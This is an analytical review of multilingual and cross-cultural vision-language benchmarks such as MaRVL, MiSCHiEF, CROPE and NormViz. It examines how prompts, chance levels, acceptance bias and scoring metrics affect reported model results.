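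The order of answer and explanation could also matter. Song and colleagues instructed their zero-shot models to use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To judge the drum caption, a model could count the players in each picture, add the numbers and compare the total with five. Cao and colleagues' format requires the verdict immediately. Reasoning first would help most on the captions where the lenient instruction does most harm, so it is hard to distinguish the two explanations using the scores. Other differences, such as how the researchers sent the two images or treated replies in the wrong format, could also have contributed.

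Both teams released their prompts with their code. Running each version on a current model and counting the errors by type would show how much the wording can matter, although it could not establish what happened with GPT-4V.

### When translation makes things worse

Song and colleagues also gave GPT-4V a translate-test, with the captions translated into English. Translation had clearly helped the models of 2021, but it lowered GPT-4V's average from 82.1% to 76.1%, with the largest losses in Turkish (8.9 points) and Tamil (8.4). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same period, fell from 72.0% to 70.2%. The other models in the comparison improved. For example, Qwen-VL, an open model trained on English and Chinese, rose from 53.9% to 58.9%.

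This makes sense if translation always loses some of the meaning but helps models that read the original language badly. A model that already reads the language well would then lose some of the meaning with no benefit.

Song and colleagues give an example of such a loss. A Chinese sentence states that the apples in the right-hand picture are *qinglüse*, which is green with a slight tinge of cyan. Google Translate turned this into "turquoise apples". GPT-4V judged the Chinese sentence correctly but was marked wrong on the English one. The model may not have made a mistake, since the apples presumably weren't turquoise. The official answer was written for the original sentence, and a mistranslation can make it wrong for the English one, so it would be a stretch to call this a failure of cultural understanding.

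Bad machine translation seems to explain only part of GPT-4V's lower score on the translated sentences. With human translations of the Chinese sentences, it scored 79.9%, only 1.5 points higher than with Google's and still 3.3 points lower than with the original Chinese. The remaining difference is about 33 of 1,012 items, so some of it may be luck.

The human translations also allow a rough repeat of the 2021 analysis that separated the causes. GPT-4V scored 81.4% on NLVR2 and 79.9% on the human English translation of the Chinese part of MaRVL. That gap is 1.5 points, compared with 11 for mUNITER and 9 for xUNITER. So the concepts that lowered the older models' scores seem to have had very little effect on GPT-4V's, at least for the Chinese part. Its remaining errors had a lot to do with sentence complexity. Song and colleagues found that its accuracy fell as sentences got longer, and long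 sentences tend to combine several claims about the two pictures.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Two papers report MaRVL scores for newer open models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters. *VFA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 62.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and 78.3% for Pangea-7B, which was trained on 6 million multimodal samples in 39 languages. *DiM3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.8% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 50.7% and 49.7% for two sizes of Palo, a model trained specifically for multilingual visual tasks.

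Several of these models do worse than GPT-4V did in early 2024, and some do no better than chance. The larger version of Palo and three experimental models that Wang and colleagues derived from LLaVA all score exactly 50.00% in Indonesian and 49.37% in Swahili. These four models probably answered "true" every time, or "false" every time, since models that guessed independently would hardly ever match to the second decimal. A model that gives the same answer to every item scores the share of items with that answer (547 of the 1,108 Swahili items is 49.37%). Its consistency would be zero, and its accuracy would not measure any understanding of pictures, languages or cultures.

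Scores far below 50% suggest a different fault. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on multilingual text without pictures, its MaRVL score dropped to 0.00%. They interpret this as damage to the connection between vision and language. That may be part of it, but a model that could not use the pictures would score about 50% by guessing. A model can get every item wrong only by reversing all its answers or by replying in a form that the scoring software does not recognise. The second seems much more likely, particularly as the same model still did well on several other tests. Another open model, Idefics3-8B, scored 26.5% before any extra training, which may have the same cause.

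Both papers try to improve multilingual performance by merging models, a way of combining the weights of two models that share an ancestor. Li and colleagues start with a language model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, which somebody has already built into a vision-language model with weights $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$. They train a separate copy of the language model on multilingual text to get $\theta_{\text{multi}}$, and add the change to the vision-language model:

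$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{multi}} - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the change applies. (They also try two refinements of this rule.) Wang and colleagues use a similar method, but they decide separately for each column of weights how much to take from either side. In both cases the visual encoder stays as it was.

Merging raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 53.5% to 65.8%, Idefics3-8B from 26.5% to 62.7% and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 49.8% to 62.9%. These are some of the largest gains on any test in the two papers, and they required no new photographs. Li and colleagues infer that the method helps with cross-cultural understanding in particular. But the merged models may instead follow instructions in Tamil or Turkish more reliably and so produce more usable answers, which would explain the gains equally well. This very likely accounts for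 most of the gain in Idefics3-8B, which began far below chance.

The individual scores also call for some caution. Wang and colleagues' merged model reaches 79.4% in Swahili but only 54.1% in English, and it is hard to think of a kind of knowledge that would produce this pattern. Li and colleagues include English in their MaRVL average. Without it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average drops from 53.5% to 51.8%. Their single-language scores are all whole numbers, which suggests they used about 100 items per language. If so, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

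As with GPT-4V, papers report different scores for Qwen2-VL-7B. Song and colleagues measured 66.2% across MaRVL's five languages, while Li and colleagues report 57.8% even with English included. A small sample could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Until researchers settle on one prompt and one way of reading the replies, comparing MaRVL scores from different papers is of little use.

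A model can also score low despite good vision. Song and colleagues split the task into steps for models that had done badly on it. A language model read the sentence and wrote an instruction for each picture, the vision-language model described the pictures one at a time, and a text-only language model compared the descriptions with the sentence. For a sentence about several pencils of different colours on the left and a single pencil on the right, the instruction for the left picture was to describe the pencils' number and colours. The description mentioned only one pencil, so the text-only model answered "false".

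With this procedure, the open model LLaVA-1.6-34B rose from 52.9% to 75.5%, and Qwen-VL from 53.9% to 70.6%. Some of the gain may come from the large language model that made the final comparison. But that comparison could not have succeeded with useless descriptions, so these models must have extracted much more information from the pictures than their original scores suggest. Because Qwen-VL was trained partly on Chinese data, Song and colleagues also had it describe the Chinese pictures in Chinese. It scored 73.4%, against 72.8% with English descriptions, a difference of about six items.

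GPT-4V improved by less than a point, to 82.9%, with the same method and GPT-4 making the final comparison. This is still the highest MaRVL average in any of these studies, largely because the 2026 papers test only small open models. The strongest current models would probably score higher, and at that level the errors in MaRVL's labels would start to matter.

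## Matching captions and images that differ only in culture

Many of MaRVL's false sentences get only a number or a position wrong. A test of cultural knowledge needs false captions that are wrong only for a cultural reason. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are two images or two captions that differ in only one respect. MiSCHiEF, by Banerjee and colleagues, pairs a kente cloth with a poncho. Counting doesn't matter here, so a model that accepts the kente caption for the picture of the poncho has most likely failed to connect the word with the garment.

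The wrong option also has to be close to the right one. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) translates the captions of 953 minimal pairs from English into 13 other languages. The pairs show ordinary scenes, such as a man feeding an elephant or a giraffe. In one experiment, which mixed two languages and used random pairs of captions instead of closely matched ones, the task became almost trivial.

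### Four tasks from one pair

MiSCHiEF's 279 cultural pairs cover food, clothing, architecture, festivals, religion, ethnicity and everyday activities. For pairs about clothing alone, the image-generation prompts specified a neutral background with no hint of the location.

Two pictures and their captions form four possible pairs, two congruent (a picture with its own caption) and two incongruent (a picture with the other picture's caption). In the caption-to-image task, the model gets one caption and picks one of the two pictures. In the image-to-caption task, it gets one picture and picks one of the two captions. In double matching, it gets both captions and both pictures and matches them. In the yes/no task, it gets one picture and one caption and judges whether the caption fits.

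In the yes/no task, every caption is true of one picture and false of the other, and every picture has one true and one false caption. A model that ignores either the picture or the caption therefore scores 50%. MaRVL's captioning rule protects only against models that ignore the pictures.

The table shows how five models did on the cultural pairs. The last two columns average the two congruent and the two incongruent combinations.

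| Model | Caption to image | Image to caption | Double matching | Correct captions accepted | Wrong captions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.7% | 87.5% | 47.3% | 99.1% | 62.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 70.6% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 82.8% | 79.9% | 57.7% | 97.7% | 49.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 47.7% | 28.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 86.2% | 57.5% | 79.7% | 84.5% |

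GPT-4o's scores warrant slight caution because none of the percentages Banerjee and colleagues report for it corresponds to a whole number of items out of 279, while nearly all of the open models' percentages do. They may have scored GPT-4o on fewer items, perhaps because it refused to answer some questions about people's ethnicity.

### The tendency to accept captions

LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered "yes" to every question about the cultural pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B leaned toward "yes" less strongly. It accepted about 99% of the correct captions but rejected only 67% of the wrong ones when the first caption was shown with the second picture, and 58% when the second caption was shown with the first. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that models are better at confirming correct captions than at rejecting wrong ones, and this is true of all four open models. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern on the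 cultural pairs, rejecting more wrong captions than the other models but also about a fifth of the correct ones.

Balanced accuracy, a common way to combine the two rates, is their average:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{correct caption}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{wrong caption})}{2}.$$

This average is (99.1 + 62.5) / 2, or 80.8%, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and (79.7 + 84.5) / 2, or 82.1%, for GPT-4o. The scores are close, but Qwen more often accepts wrong captions, while GPT-4o more often rejects correct ones. If a museum used the models to check its photograph labels, and 90% of the labels were correct, Qwen would be right about 95% of the time and GPT-4o about 80%. But Qwen would miss more than a third of the wrong labels, which are what the museum wants to find, and GPT-4o would miss about 15%. A study should report acceptance and rejection separately because no single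 number can show this difference.

An earlier test with real photographs found the same tendency in many more models. For *CROPE*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,060 yes/no questions in English about whether a photograph shows a particular thing. They took most of their concepts and images from MaRVL and a follow-up dataset, but kept only the 40 concepts per language with articles in the fewest language editions of Wikipedia. The *thavil*, a South Indian drum, has articles in 11 languages, compared with 267 for the cat. For the wrong answers, they looked for things similar in appearance, use or origin, such as another kind of drum, and used a vision-language model to pick the ones most likely to fool it. Three speakers of the concept's language then judged each question.

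The right answer was "yes" for 35.3% of CROPE's questions. Twelve of the fourteen open models said "yes" more often than that, and Molmo said it 66.7% of the time. Some models said "yes" too rarely, including Gemini 1.5 Pro at 30.0%. CROPE also has a consistency score, which counts a photograph only if the model gets both its "yes" and its "no" questions right. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2% on this measure, below the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's 60.1%, probably because Pro rejected too many correct names. GPT-4o said "yes" 37.6% of the time, close to the true share, and had by far the highest consistency score, 82.5%.

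When Nikandrou and colleagues added a Wikipedia summary of the concept to the question, every open model answered "yes" even more often, and most became less accurate. By contrast, people who did not know the concepts scored well above chance with a summary alone, and higher still with a summary and an example picture.

A 2026 test of Arabic-speaking models suggests that trouble with the language of a question can also cause over-acceptance. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, collected 9,990 photographs from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. GPT-4.1 supplied one true statement and two plausible false ones for each. One photograph shows a *khanjar*, a traditional dagger, and the false statements call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. If $A$ is the share of true statements a model accepts, and $H$ is how often it then accepts at least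 one of the false ones, the share of photographs it gets entirely right is

$$A \times (1 - H).$$

Two of the models, AIN and Fanar, are versions of Qwen with further training on Arabic language and culture. With statements in Egyptian and Levantine Arabic, AIN accepted 97% of the true statements, but in 79% of those cases it also accepted a false one, so it got only about 20% of the photographs entirely right. Fanar accepted 71% of the true statements and also accepted a false one in 15% of those cases, so it got about 60% of the photographs entirely right, although a test with only true statements would have ranked it below AIN.

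In English, AIN got about 80% of the same photographs entirely right, so it must have recognised most of what they showed. Its failures in dialect more likely come from a tendency to answer "yes" when it has difficulty reading the statement than from not knowing the objects. Mousi and colleagues used machine translation to produce the Arabic versions, which may have made this worse.

The instructions also affected the results. In Modern Standard Arabic, AIN accepted false statements after a true one 55% of the time when it gave only an answer, 35% when it answered and then justified itself, and 66% when it reasoned first. The drop to 35% must be due to the wording of the prompt, since the justification came after the answer. Reasoning first might help with MaRVL's counting sentences, but the rise to 66% shows that it doesn't always help. The effect depends on the model, since Gemma-3-27B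 accepted fewer false statements in Arabic when it reasoned first.

Some of the errors in this test may be reasonable answers. One statement is that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and is visible in a dish of biryani. After reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B identified the star anise in the picture but answered "false" because it treated the claim about cooking as doubtful. Two people who checked 15% of the data agreed only about 78% of the time on whether a statement was correct.

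### Choosing captions, choosing images and double matching

Banerjee and colleagues also conclude that models choose between captions more accurately than between images. On the cultural pairs, only Qwen2.5-VL-3B did better with captions, and the other four models did better with images. The conclusion seems to be based on the safety half of MiSCHiEF, which has pairs such as a woman plugging a lamp into an outlet and a woman plugging in a fork. On the safety pairs, three of the five models did better with captions, by 28 to 34 points.

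The results don't safely support the reverse conclusion either. When choosing between two captions, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 38.0% and 28.7%, too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance. They scored 87.4% and 79.5% on the same task with the safety pairs, so the low scores probably come from a fault in the prompt or in how the software read the replies. Of the other three models, Qwen did 25 points better with captions, GPT-4o did 7 points better with images, and Phi-3.5's difference of 3 points amounts to eight items. These three results are too little evidence for a general rule.

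Manea and colleagues used a stricter procedure. They gave generative models every choice in both orders and required both answers to be right, so a model that always picks the left option scores zero. Choosing between images was slightly harder on average than choosing between captions. Their pairs are not about culture, but the result suggests the difference is real and fairly small.

The yes/no answers offer another check on the choice tasks. Suppose a researcher has a caption and two pictures and asks the model about each picture separately. The researcher picks the picture that gets a "yes", and tosses a coin if both get the same answer. If the model accepts the right picture with probability $h$ and the wrong one with probability $f$, this procedure is right with probability

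$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - f}{2} = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2},$$

which is the balanced accuracy. Qwen would therefore score 80.8% on caption to image with this method, yet it scored only 62.7% when it saw both pictures at once. It probably handles prompts with two pictures badly, which is a technical weakness and says little about what it knows of kente or ponchos.

Double matching has a similar problem. GPT-4o chose the right picture for a single caption 93.24% of the time, but scored only 57.47% when it had to match two captions with two pictures. It could have scored about 93% by matching one caption and assigning the remaining picture to the other caption. A lack of cultural knowledge can't explain the drop, because the model could tell most of the pictures apart when given a single caption.

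Banerjee and colleagues give the chance level for double matching as 25%. That would be correct if a model chose a picture for each caption independently and could choose the same one twice. But if each caption must go with a different picture, there are only two possible matchings, and guessing would be right half the time. The scores fit a chance level of 50% much better. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which said "yes" to everything, scored 50.2%, and it is hard to believe that this is twice the chance level. With 279 items, a model guessing between two matchings would score between about 44% and 56% in 19 runs out of 20. GPT-4o and Phi-3.5 are just above this range and InternVL2.5 is just below it. So if the chance level is 50%, none of the five models did much better than guessing.

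### How cultural the differences are

The pairs vary a lot in how much cultural knowledge they require. A model has to know what goes into pho and ramen to tell them apart. But it can solve an architecture pair by looking at the shape of the roofs, which are flat in Tunisia and steeply pitched in Norway. A portrait of a Black woman and one of a White woman differ in skin colour. Another pair shows covered bazaars and open courtyards, both in Turkey, so the captions do not differ in culture.

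Many pictures also differ in more than one respect. The captions for a potter in Mexico and a potter in Kenya differ by one word, but the editing instructions call for new people, clothes, tools, buildings and surroundings. A model needs to recognize only one of these clues to match the captions to the images.

A model could match even the kente pair without knowing what kente is. A poncho has a distinctive shape and is well known in English-speaking countries, so the model could identify the poncho and assign the other picture to the other caption. One way to prevent this is to give the model no options to choose from. In CulturalBind, a successor to CROPE, Nikandrou and colleagues ask models to name the thing in a photograph, and GPT-5.2 scored only 44.6%. Some of the concepts differ from CROPE's, but the low score suggests that producing the right name is much harder than rejecting a wrong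 one.

MiSCHiEF is small, so scores for individual categories such as clothing would be much less certain than the overall scores. Banerjee and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed, so a rerun might give somewhat different results. Without a full set of human scores, it is unclear how many pairs an informed person would find ambiguous.

The generated pictures are another reason for doubt. For *CultureCLIP*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) generated a large training set of paired pictures and used a vision-language model to filter out bad ones. The filter rated the surviving architecture pictures 4.0 out of 5 on average for cultural accuracy, while three human experts rated a sample of them 2.9. For scenes of daily life, the two ratings were almost the same. MiSCHiEF's pictures may well be better, since they come from a different generator and people checked them, but the gap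 is a reason to have local reviewers check categories like architecture.

CultureCLIP's training set has the advantage of pairing concepts that look alike. For example, Yuelao, the god of love and marriage, and Taishang Laojun, a Daoist patriarch, are both elderly Chinese deities. Yuelao has a red thread and Taishang Laojun has an alchemy furnace, so a model has to know what these objects mean to tell the two deities apart.

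*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models understand what a visible difference means. In one pair of images, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four koi in one image and three in the other. To classify both correctly, a model must count the fish and know that four make an offensive gift, because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". The model receives one image at a time with the name of the country, and classifies the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. Annotators from the 16 countries in the dataset kept 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs.

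A model earns credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so random guessing would succeed one time in nine. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 25.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%. When Yerukola and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2 rose to 45.3%. Vision therefore accounts for part of the difficulty, but the model still failed on more than half of the pairs when given descriptions. The pairs are less minimal than the koi example suggests, since about 65% of them use separately generated pictures. The distinction between "meaningful" and "neutral" is also less clear than the one between kente and a poncho, so some of the failures may be differences of opinion.

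## Pairwise captioning and how the captions are rated

In pairwise captioning, the model writes its own caption for two photographs instead of accepting or rejecting an existing one. Cao and colleagues took one pair of photographs for each of MaRVL's 429 concepts: 95 pairs for Indonesian, 94 for Chinese, 83 for Tamil, 79 for Turkish and 78 for Swahili. They drew the pairs at random from the items whose official answer was "true", so each pair came with a human caption that was supposed to be true of it. GPT-4V received the two photographs and a prompt in the language of the concept. The Chinese prompt names the concept, asks for one sentence of about 10 to 40 characters describing it in both pictures, and tells the model to focus on the concept.

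The researchers then recruited 108 native speakers through Prolific, a website for paid survey work. After a tutorial and an attention test, each rater judged five pairs. Raters scored each caption from 1 to 7 for correctness and again for cultural relevance, then picked the better caption in each pair or marked both as good or both as bad.

One Turkish pair is for the concept of basketball. The human caption, translated into English, is "The picture on the left shows only one person playing with a basketball." GPT-4V wrote, "In both pictures, Turkish national basketball team players dominate the ball during the match."

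### Automatic scores

Researchers usually score captions with software, because human raters are slow and expensive. BLEU, one of the oldest measures, counts the word sequences that a caption shares with a reference caption written by a person:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the caption's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ lowers the score of captions that are shorter than the reference. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches it with the most similar word in the other caption. "Player" therefore gets some credit for resembling "person". Distinct-1 needs no reference. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it measures only how varied the vocabulary is.

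These measures capture little about the two basketball captions, and none of them depends on whether the players are Turkish. In translation, the captions share only the words "the" and "basketball" and no two-word sequence, so BLEU would be zero even if both were accurate. Distinct-1 is 12/13 for the human caption and 13/14 for GPT-4V's, because each repeats only the word "the".

Cao and colleagues rejected BLEU as unable to reflect cultural awareness. They computed BERTScore and distinct-1 but found the results too similar to support any conclusion. BERTScore could not have shown whether GPT-4V's caption was better than the human one anyway, because the human caption was the natural reference and a high score would only show that the two were similar. Yun and Kim (2024), in *CIC*, similarly object that the people who wrote the standard reference captions may have paid little attention to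 cultural detail. A model that names a kimono could then score lower than one that mentions only clothes.

CLIPScore needs no reference because it uses CLIP to measure how similar a text is to the picture. But CLIP has its own gaps in cultural knowledge. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, had five models write children's stories from a picture and a nationality. The CLIP-based results favoured SmolVLM2, the smallest model, but two people and a language model rated its stories only 3.42 out of 10 for cultural authenticity, compared with 6.28 for the larger Gemma3 12B. Mukherjee and Ghosh suspect that a bias in CLIP explains the reversal.

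### How the raters scored the captions

The human ratings do separate the captions.

| Language | Correctness, human | Correctness, GPT-4V | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-4V | Human caption preferred | GPT-4V preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.02 | 5.68 | 2.71 | 4.24 | 10.3% | 59.5% |
| Indonesian | 5.92 | 5.62 | 2.72 | 3.28 | 17.9% | 41.5% |
| Swahili | 5.07 | 5.37 | 3.73 | 4.17 | 20.2% | 55.1% |
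| Tamil | 5.00 | 5.58 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 15.5% | 47.9% |
| Turkish | 4.19 | 5.55 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 15.4% | 59.4% |
| Average | 5.04 | 5.56 | 2.98 | 3.85 | 15.9% | 52.7% |

GPT-4V's captions had higher relevance scores in all five languages and higher correctness scores in all but Indonesian. On average, raters marked both captions as good in 21.0% of judgments and both as bad in 10.4%.

The 108 raters should have made 540 judgments, at five pairs each. The printed percentages match totals of 126 for Chinese, 106 for Indonesian, 89 for Swahili, 71 for Tamil and 143 for Turkish, which add up to 535, or about 1.25 per pair. Most pairs therefore probably had only one rater, and at least 12 of the 83 Tamil pairs had none. With so few repeated ratings, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a poor caption or a strict rater. By contrast, *CAIRe* (2025), a study of how relevant images are to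 different cultures, collected 20 ratings per image in each of ten countries.

The overall preference is still too strong to be luck. By the same reconstruction, raters chose GPT-4V's caption 287 times and the human one 83 times. But the 0.3-point gaps in correctness in Indonesian and Swahili could both be chance if the difference between the two captions' scores typically varied by about 2 points from one judgment to the next. The average gap also depends heavily on the low score of the Turkish human captions, and shrinks from 0.52 to 0.31 without Turkish.

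GPT-4V's average relevance score is slightly below 4, the midpoint of the scale, but its captions may still have been good, because the score also depends on how much culture there was to describe in the pictures. MaRVL includes concepts such as the carrot, and an excellent description of some carrots would deserve a low score for cultural relevance. The average is therefore more useful for comparing two captions of the same pictures than for judging either one on its own.

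### Whether GPT-4V beat the human writers

Cao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V surpasses people at writing cultural captions, and they suggest using it to help build future benchmarks. The ratings support a narrower claim, because the people and the model had different tasks. MaRVL's translators had to tell pairs of pictures apart, so they had reason to count the basketball players but not to name their team. GPT-4V had to describe the concept in both pictures. Cao and colleagues print five human captions as additional examples, one for each language, and three of them mention only one of the two pictures. Those captions suit MaRVL's purpose, but a rater who expects a description of both pictures will naturally prefer the model's caption.

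The correctness scores support the same conclusion. All of the human captions in the comparison came from items with the answer "true", and nearly all of MaRVL's labels are accurate. If the raters had scored only whether a caption was true, the human captions should have averaged close to 7, but they averaged 5.04. The Turkish captions scored lowest, at 4.19, although their labels are no less accurate than average. The raters probably took "correctness" to mean how well a sentence describes the pictures. If so, GPT-4V's higher score does not show that it made fewer false statements.

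The written summary of the results also overstates the difference. Cao and colleagues write that raters considered less than 30% of the human captions good. But raters preferred the human caption in 15.9% of judgments and marked both as good in another 21.0%, about 37% in total. The same sum for GPT-4V is about 74%, which may be where the statement that approximately 70% of annotators found its captions more acceptable comes from. Neither sum measures how many captions raters considered good, since a rater can prefer the less bad of two bad captions or the better of two good ones.

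A fairer comparison would ask people to write captions that convey culture. Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on the GPT-4V study, came close to this in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*. They used VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people and captioned by crowdworkers. They hired 165 people to find photographs related to their own cultural background and suggest better captions that included the cultural content, as if describing the picture to a visually impaired friend. More than 96% of them suggested a revision. The researchers kept photographs that at least two people had chosen, which left 324 photographs and 648 captions from 60 cultures.

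A new group of raters then ranked captions for 100 of the photographs. They preferred the human cultural captions to those of all six models, including GPT-4o, so the earlier win over human writers was not repeated once the writers had a similar task. The comparison somewhat favours the human writers, because they chose photographs of things they already knew. The models were also given only single photographs, many of them blurry, without being told what was in them.

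The same study shows that automatic scores can differ sharply from human ratings. It used both an ordinary prompt and one that asked for cultural information. With the cultural prompt, GPT-4o's score on CIDEr, a measure that gives more weight to distinctive words than BLEU does, dropped from 99.8 to 72.8, even with the human cultural captions as the reference. Yet raters preferred the culturally prompted captions for four of the six models. The cultural prompt may simply have produced longer captions, which overlap measures tend to penalise.

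In pairwise captioning, GPT-4V also had the advantage of being given the concept in the prompt. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried GPT-4V on 20 MaRVL photographs through Be My Eyes, an app that describes surroundings to blind users. In one example, the model described a chef in front of a vertical rotisserie with a large piece of meat, but did not use the word *döner*. In another, it described *sambar*, a South Indian lentil stew, as a vegetable soup. The app may encourage plain descriptions, so the model may still have recognised the dishes. But a prompt that already contains the word *döner* gives the model at least one cultural term to use in its caption.

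### Cultural detail that the pictures may not support

A model can guess a national team from a prompt that is in Turkish and mentions basketball, without recognizing a shirt or badge in the image. If GPT-4V's basketball caption is such a guess, it could still earn a high score for cultural relevance, and it would lose points for correctness only if the rater checked the shirts.

Raters may not have had time to check the captions. The Chinese raters spent 3.44 minutes on average, or about 40 seconds per pair. For each pair, they had to look at two pictures, read two captions, give four scores and choose a winner. Some claims are also impossible to check from a photograph. For a Tamil pair showing saris, GPT-4V described the red one as suited to rituals, which may be a reasonable inference or just a conventional description of a red sari.

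GPT-4V did not always attach the prompt's culture to what it described. For a Chinese pair on noodles, it described one dish as an Asian-style soup with meatballs and the other as Italian-style noodles with minced meat and parmesan. The human caption mentioned only plates, bowls and chopsticks. If GPT-4V identified the dishes correctly, its caption deserved the higher relevance score. Without a separate check of each cultural claim, readers cannot tell from the ratings whether the model recognized what was in the images or made a guess that happened to be right or wrong.

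Bai, Borah and colleagues (2024) show in *The Power of Many* that captions can contain more cultural vocabulary without being more accurate. They had several copies of the open model LLaVA-1.5-13B discuss a photograph in the roles of people from China, India and Romania, and then combined the discussion into one caption. To measure cultural content, they counted how many different words in each caption appeared on a list of cultural terms. Captions from the discussion averaged 26.0 such words, compared with about 14.5 for a single copy of the model and 15.6 for the best human writer from each country. But when annotators checked captions for 90 photographs, they judged 94.5% of the human captions correct, compared with 64.6% from the single model and 60.2% from the discussion.

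One incorrect caption connected the bells in an Indian photograph with Christmas. The measure counts cultural words without checking them against the picture, so it counts this mistake as cultural awareness. LLaVA-1.5 was much weaker than GPT-4V, and a current model would make fewer such errors, so the percentages don't apply to current models, but the flaw in the measure remains.

Human ratings can also miss errors if the question is too narrow. Yun and Kim asked 45 people from four broad cultural groups to choose which of four captions best described the cultural elements of a picture. Their own system, which asks a model about clothing, buildings, food, music and religion before writing the caption, won between 43% and 62% of the votes, depending on the group. The survey had no separate question about accuracy, so a rater could not record that the most culturally detailed caption was also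 partly wrong. Cao and colleagues handled this better by scoring correctness separately.

### Scoring names and interpretations

Another approach is to require accuracy and cultural content together. Burda-Lassen, Chadha and colleagues (2024), in *How Culturally Aware Are Vision-Language Models?*, propose the Cultural Awareness Score. A caption earns a point only if it describes the picture correctly, gives the correct cultural meaning, and contains nothing toxic or offensive. For $n$ captions, the score is

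$$\text{CAS} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if caption $i$ meets all three conditions and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit, so a model can't make up for a false statement by adding more cultural words.

The researchers applied the score to 1,500 images of dances, mythological creatures, symbols and similar subjects. Gemini Pro Vision scored 36%, GPT-4V 28%, LLaVA 13% and OpenFlamingo 8%. For a picture of an *omamori*, a Japanese amulet, GPT-4V described a decorative knot on a blank gift tag, and Gemini named a different kind of Japanese talisman. Both captions scored zero, but they contained plausible Japanese details, and either might have done well in a survey that asked only about cultural relevance.

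In practice, the score depends a lot on naming the object. For a tile picture of a woman holding a cornucopia, Gemini earned the point by using the word "cornucopia" without explaining what it stands for. GPT-4V mentioned symbols of abundance and fertility but not the word, and did not earn it. The stated definition requires the cultural meaning, so arguably GPT-4V should have earned the point and Gemini should not. What looks like a technical fault also lowered GPT-4V's total. The model refused to caption, or produced distorted captions for, 55% of the images of signs and symbols, and in one reply it described an image as completely black.

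A single point per caption cannot show how deep a description goes. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,410 artworks from eight traditions, each with an expert critique written in Chinese and English. It divides each critique into five layers: what is visible, technique, symbolism, historical context and philosophy of art. For a Chinese ink painting, a critic might identify plum blossoms, describe the ink wash, explain that the blossoms stand for resilience, place the artist in a tradition, and discuss whether the painting has "spirit resonance", a classical ideal of Chinese painting.

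Each tradition has a checklist of 25 to 30 topics spread over these layers. The score for a model's critique is the share of topics it covers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{topics found in the critique}}{\text{topics on the checklist for that tradition}}.$$

In a trial with 336 artworks, five models covered 78% to 89% of the topics in the first two layers, but only 41% to 58% in the other three. Gemini-2.5-Pro covered the most in both groups, with 89.2% and 58.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that cultural interpretation is much harder for models than describing what is visible.

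Some of this drop reflects how people write about art, since the experts' critiques also covered fewer topics outside the first two layers (70% to 89%, compared with at least 93% in the first two). The models' drop of 31 to 40 points is still larger, so the conclusion probably holds in a weaker form. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because experts labelled the topics in their own critiques, while software searched the models' critiques for keywords and synonyms.

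The keyword search has the same weakness as counting cultural words. Experts who reviewed its matches accepted only 78% of them. Yu and colleagues also found that models often use a term such as "spirit resonance" without explaining how it applies to the painting, and a keyword search would still count it. They tested whether a critique stuffed with keywords could cheat the measure, and it covered only 31% of the topics. This is some reassurance against deliberate cheating, but a fluent critique that misapplies terms is the more likely problem. They describe the measure as a rough diagnostic, not a way to rank models.

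### Language models as raters

Checking every cultural claim by hand is expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. The first thing to check is the model's instructions. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) tests models on Bengali culture, but its prompt for the judge lists only relevance, clarity, conciseness and creativity, and defines relevance as similarity to a reference caption. A judge following these instructions could give a high score to a caption that leaves out the same cultural details as the reference.

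Many studies also rely on such judges without testing them in the language they score. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Eight did not check the judge directly, and three of these scored text in low-resource languages. The review also cites evidence that judges agree less with people about answers that require culturally specific knowledge.

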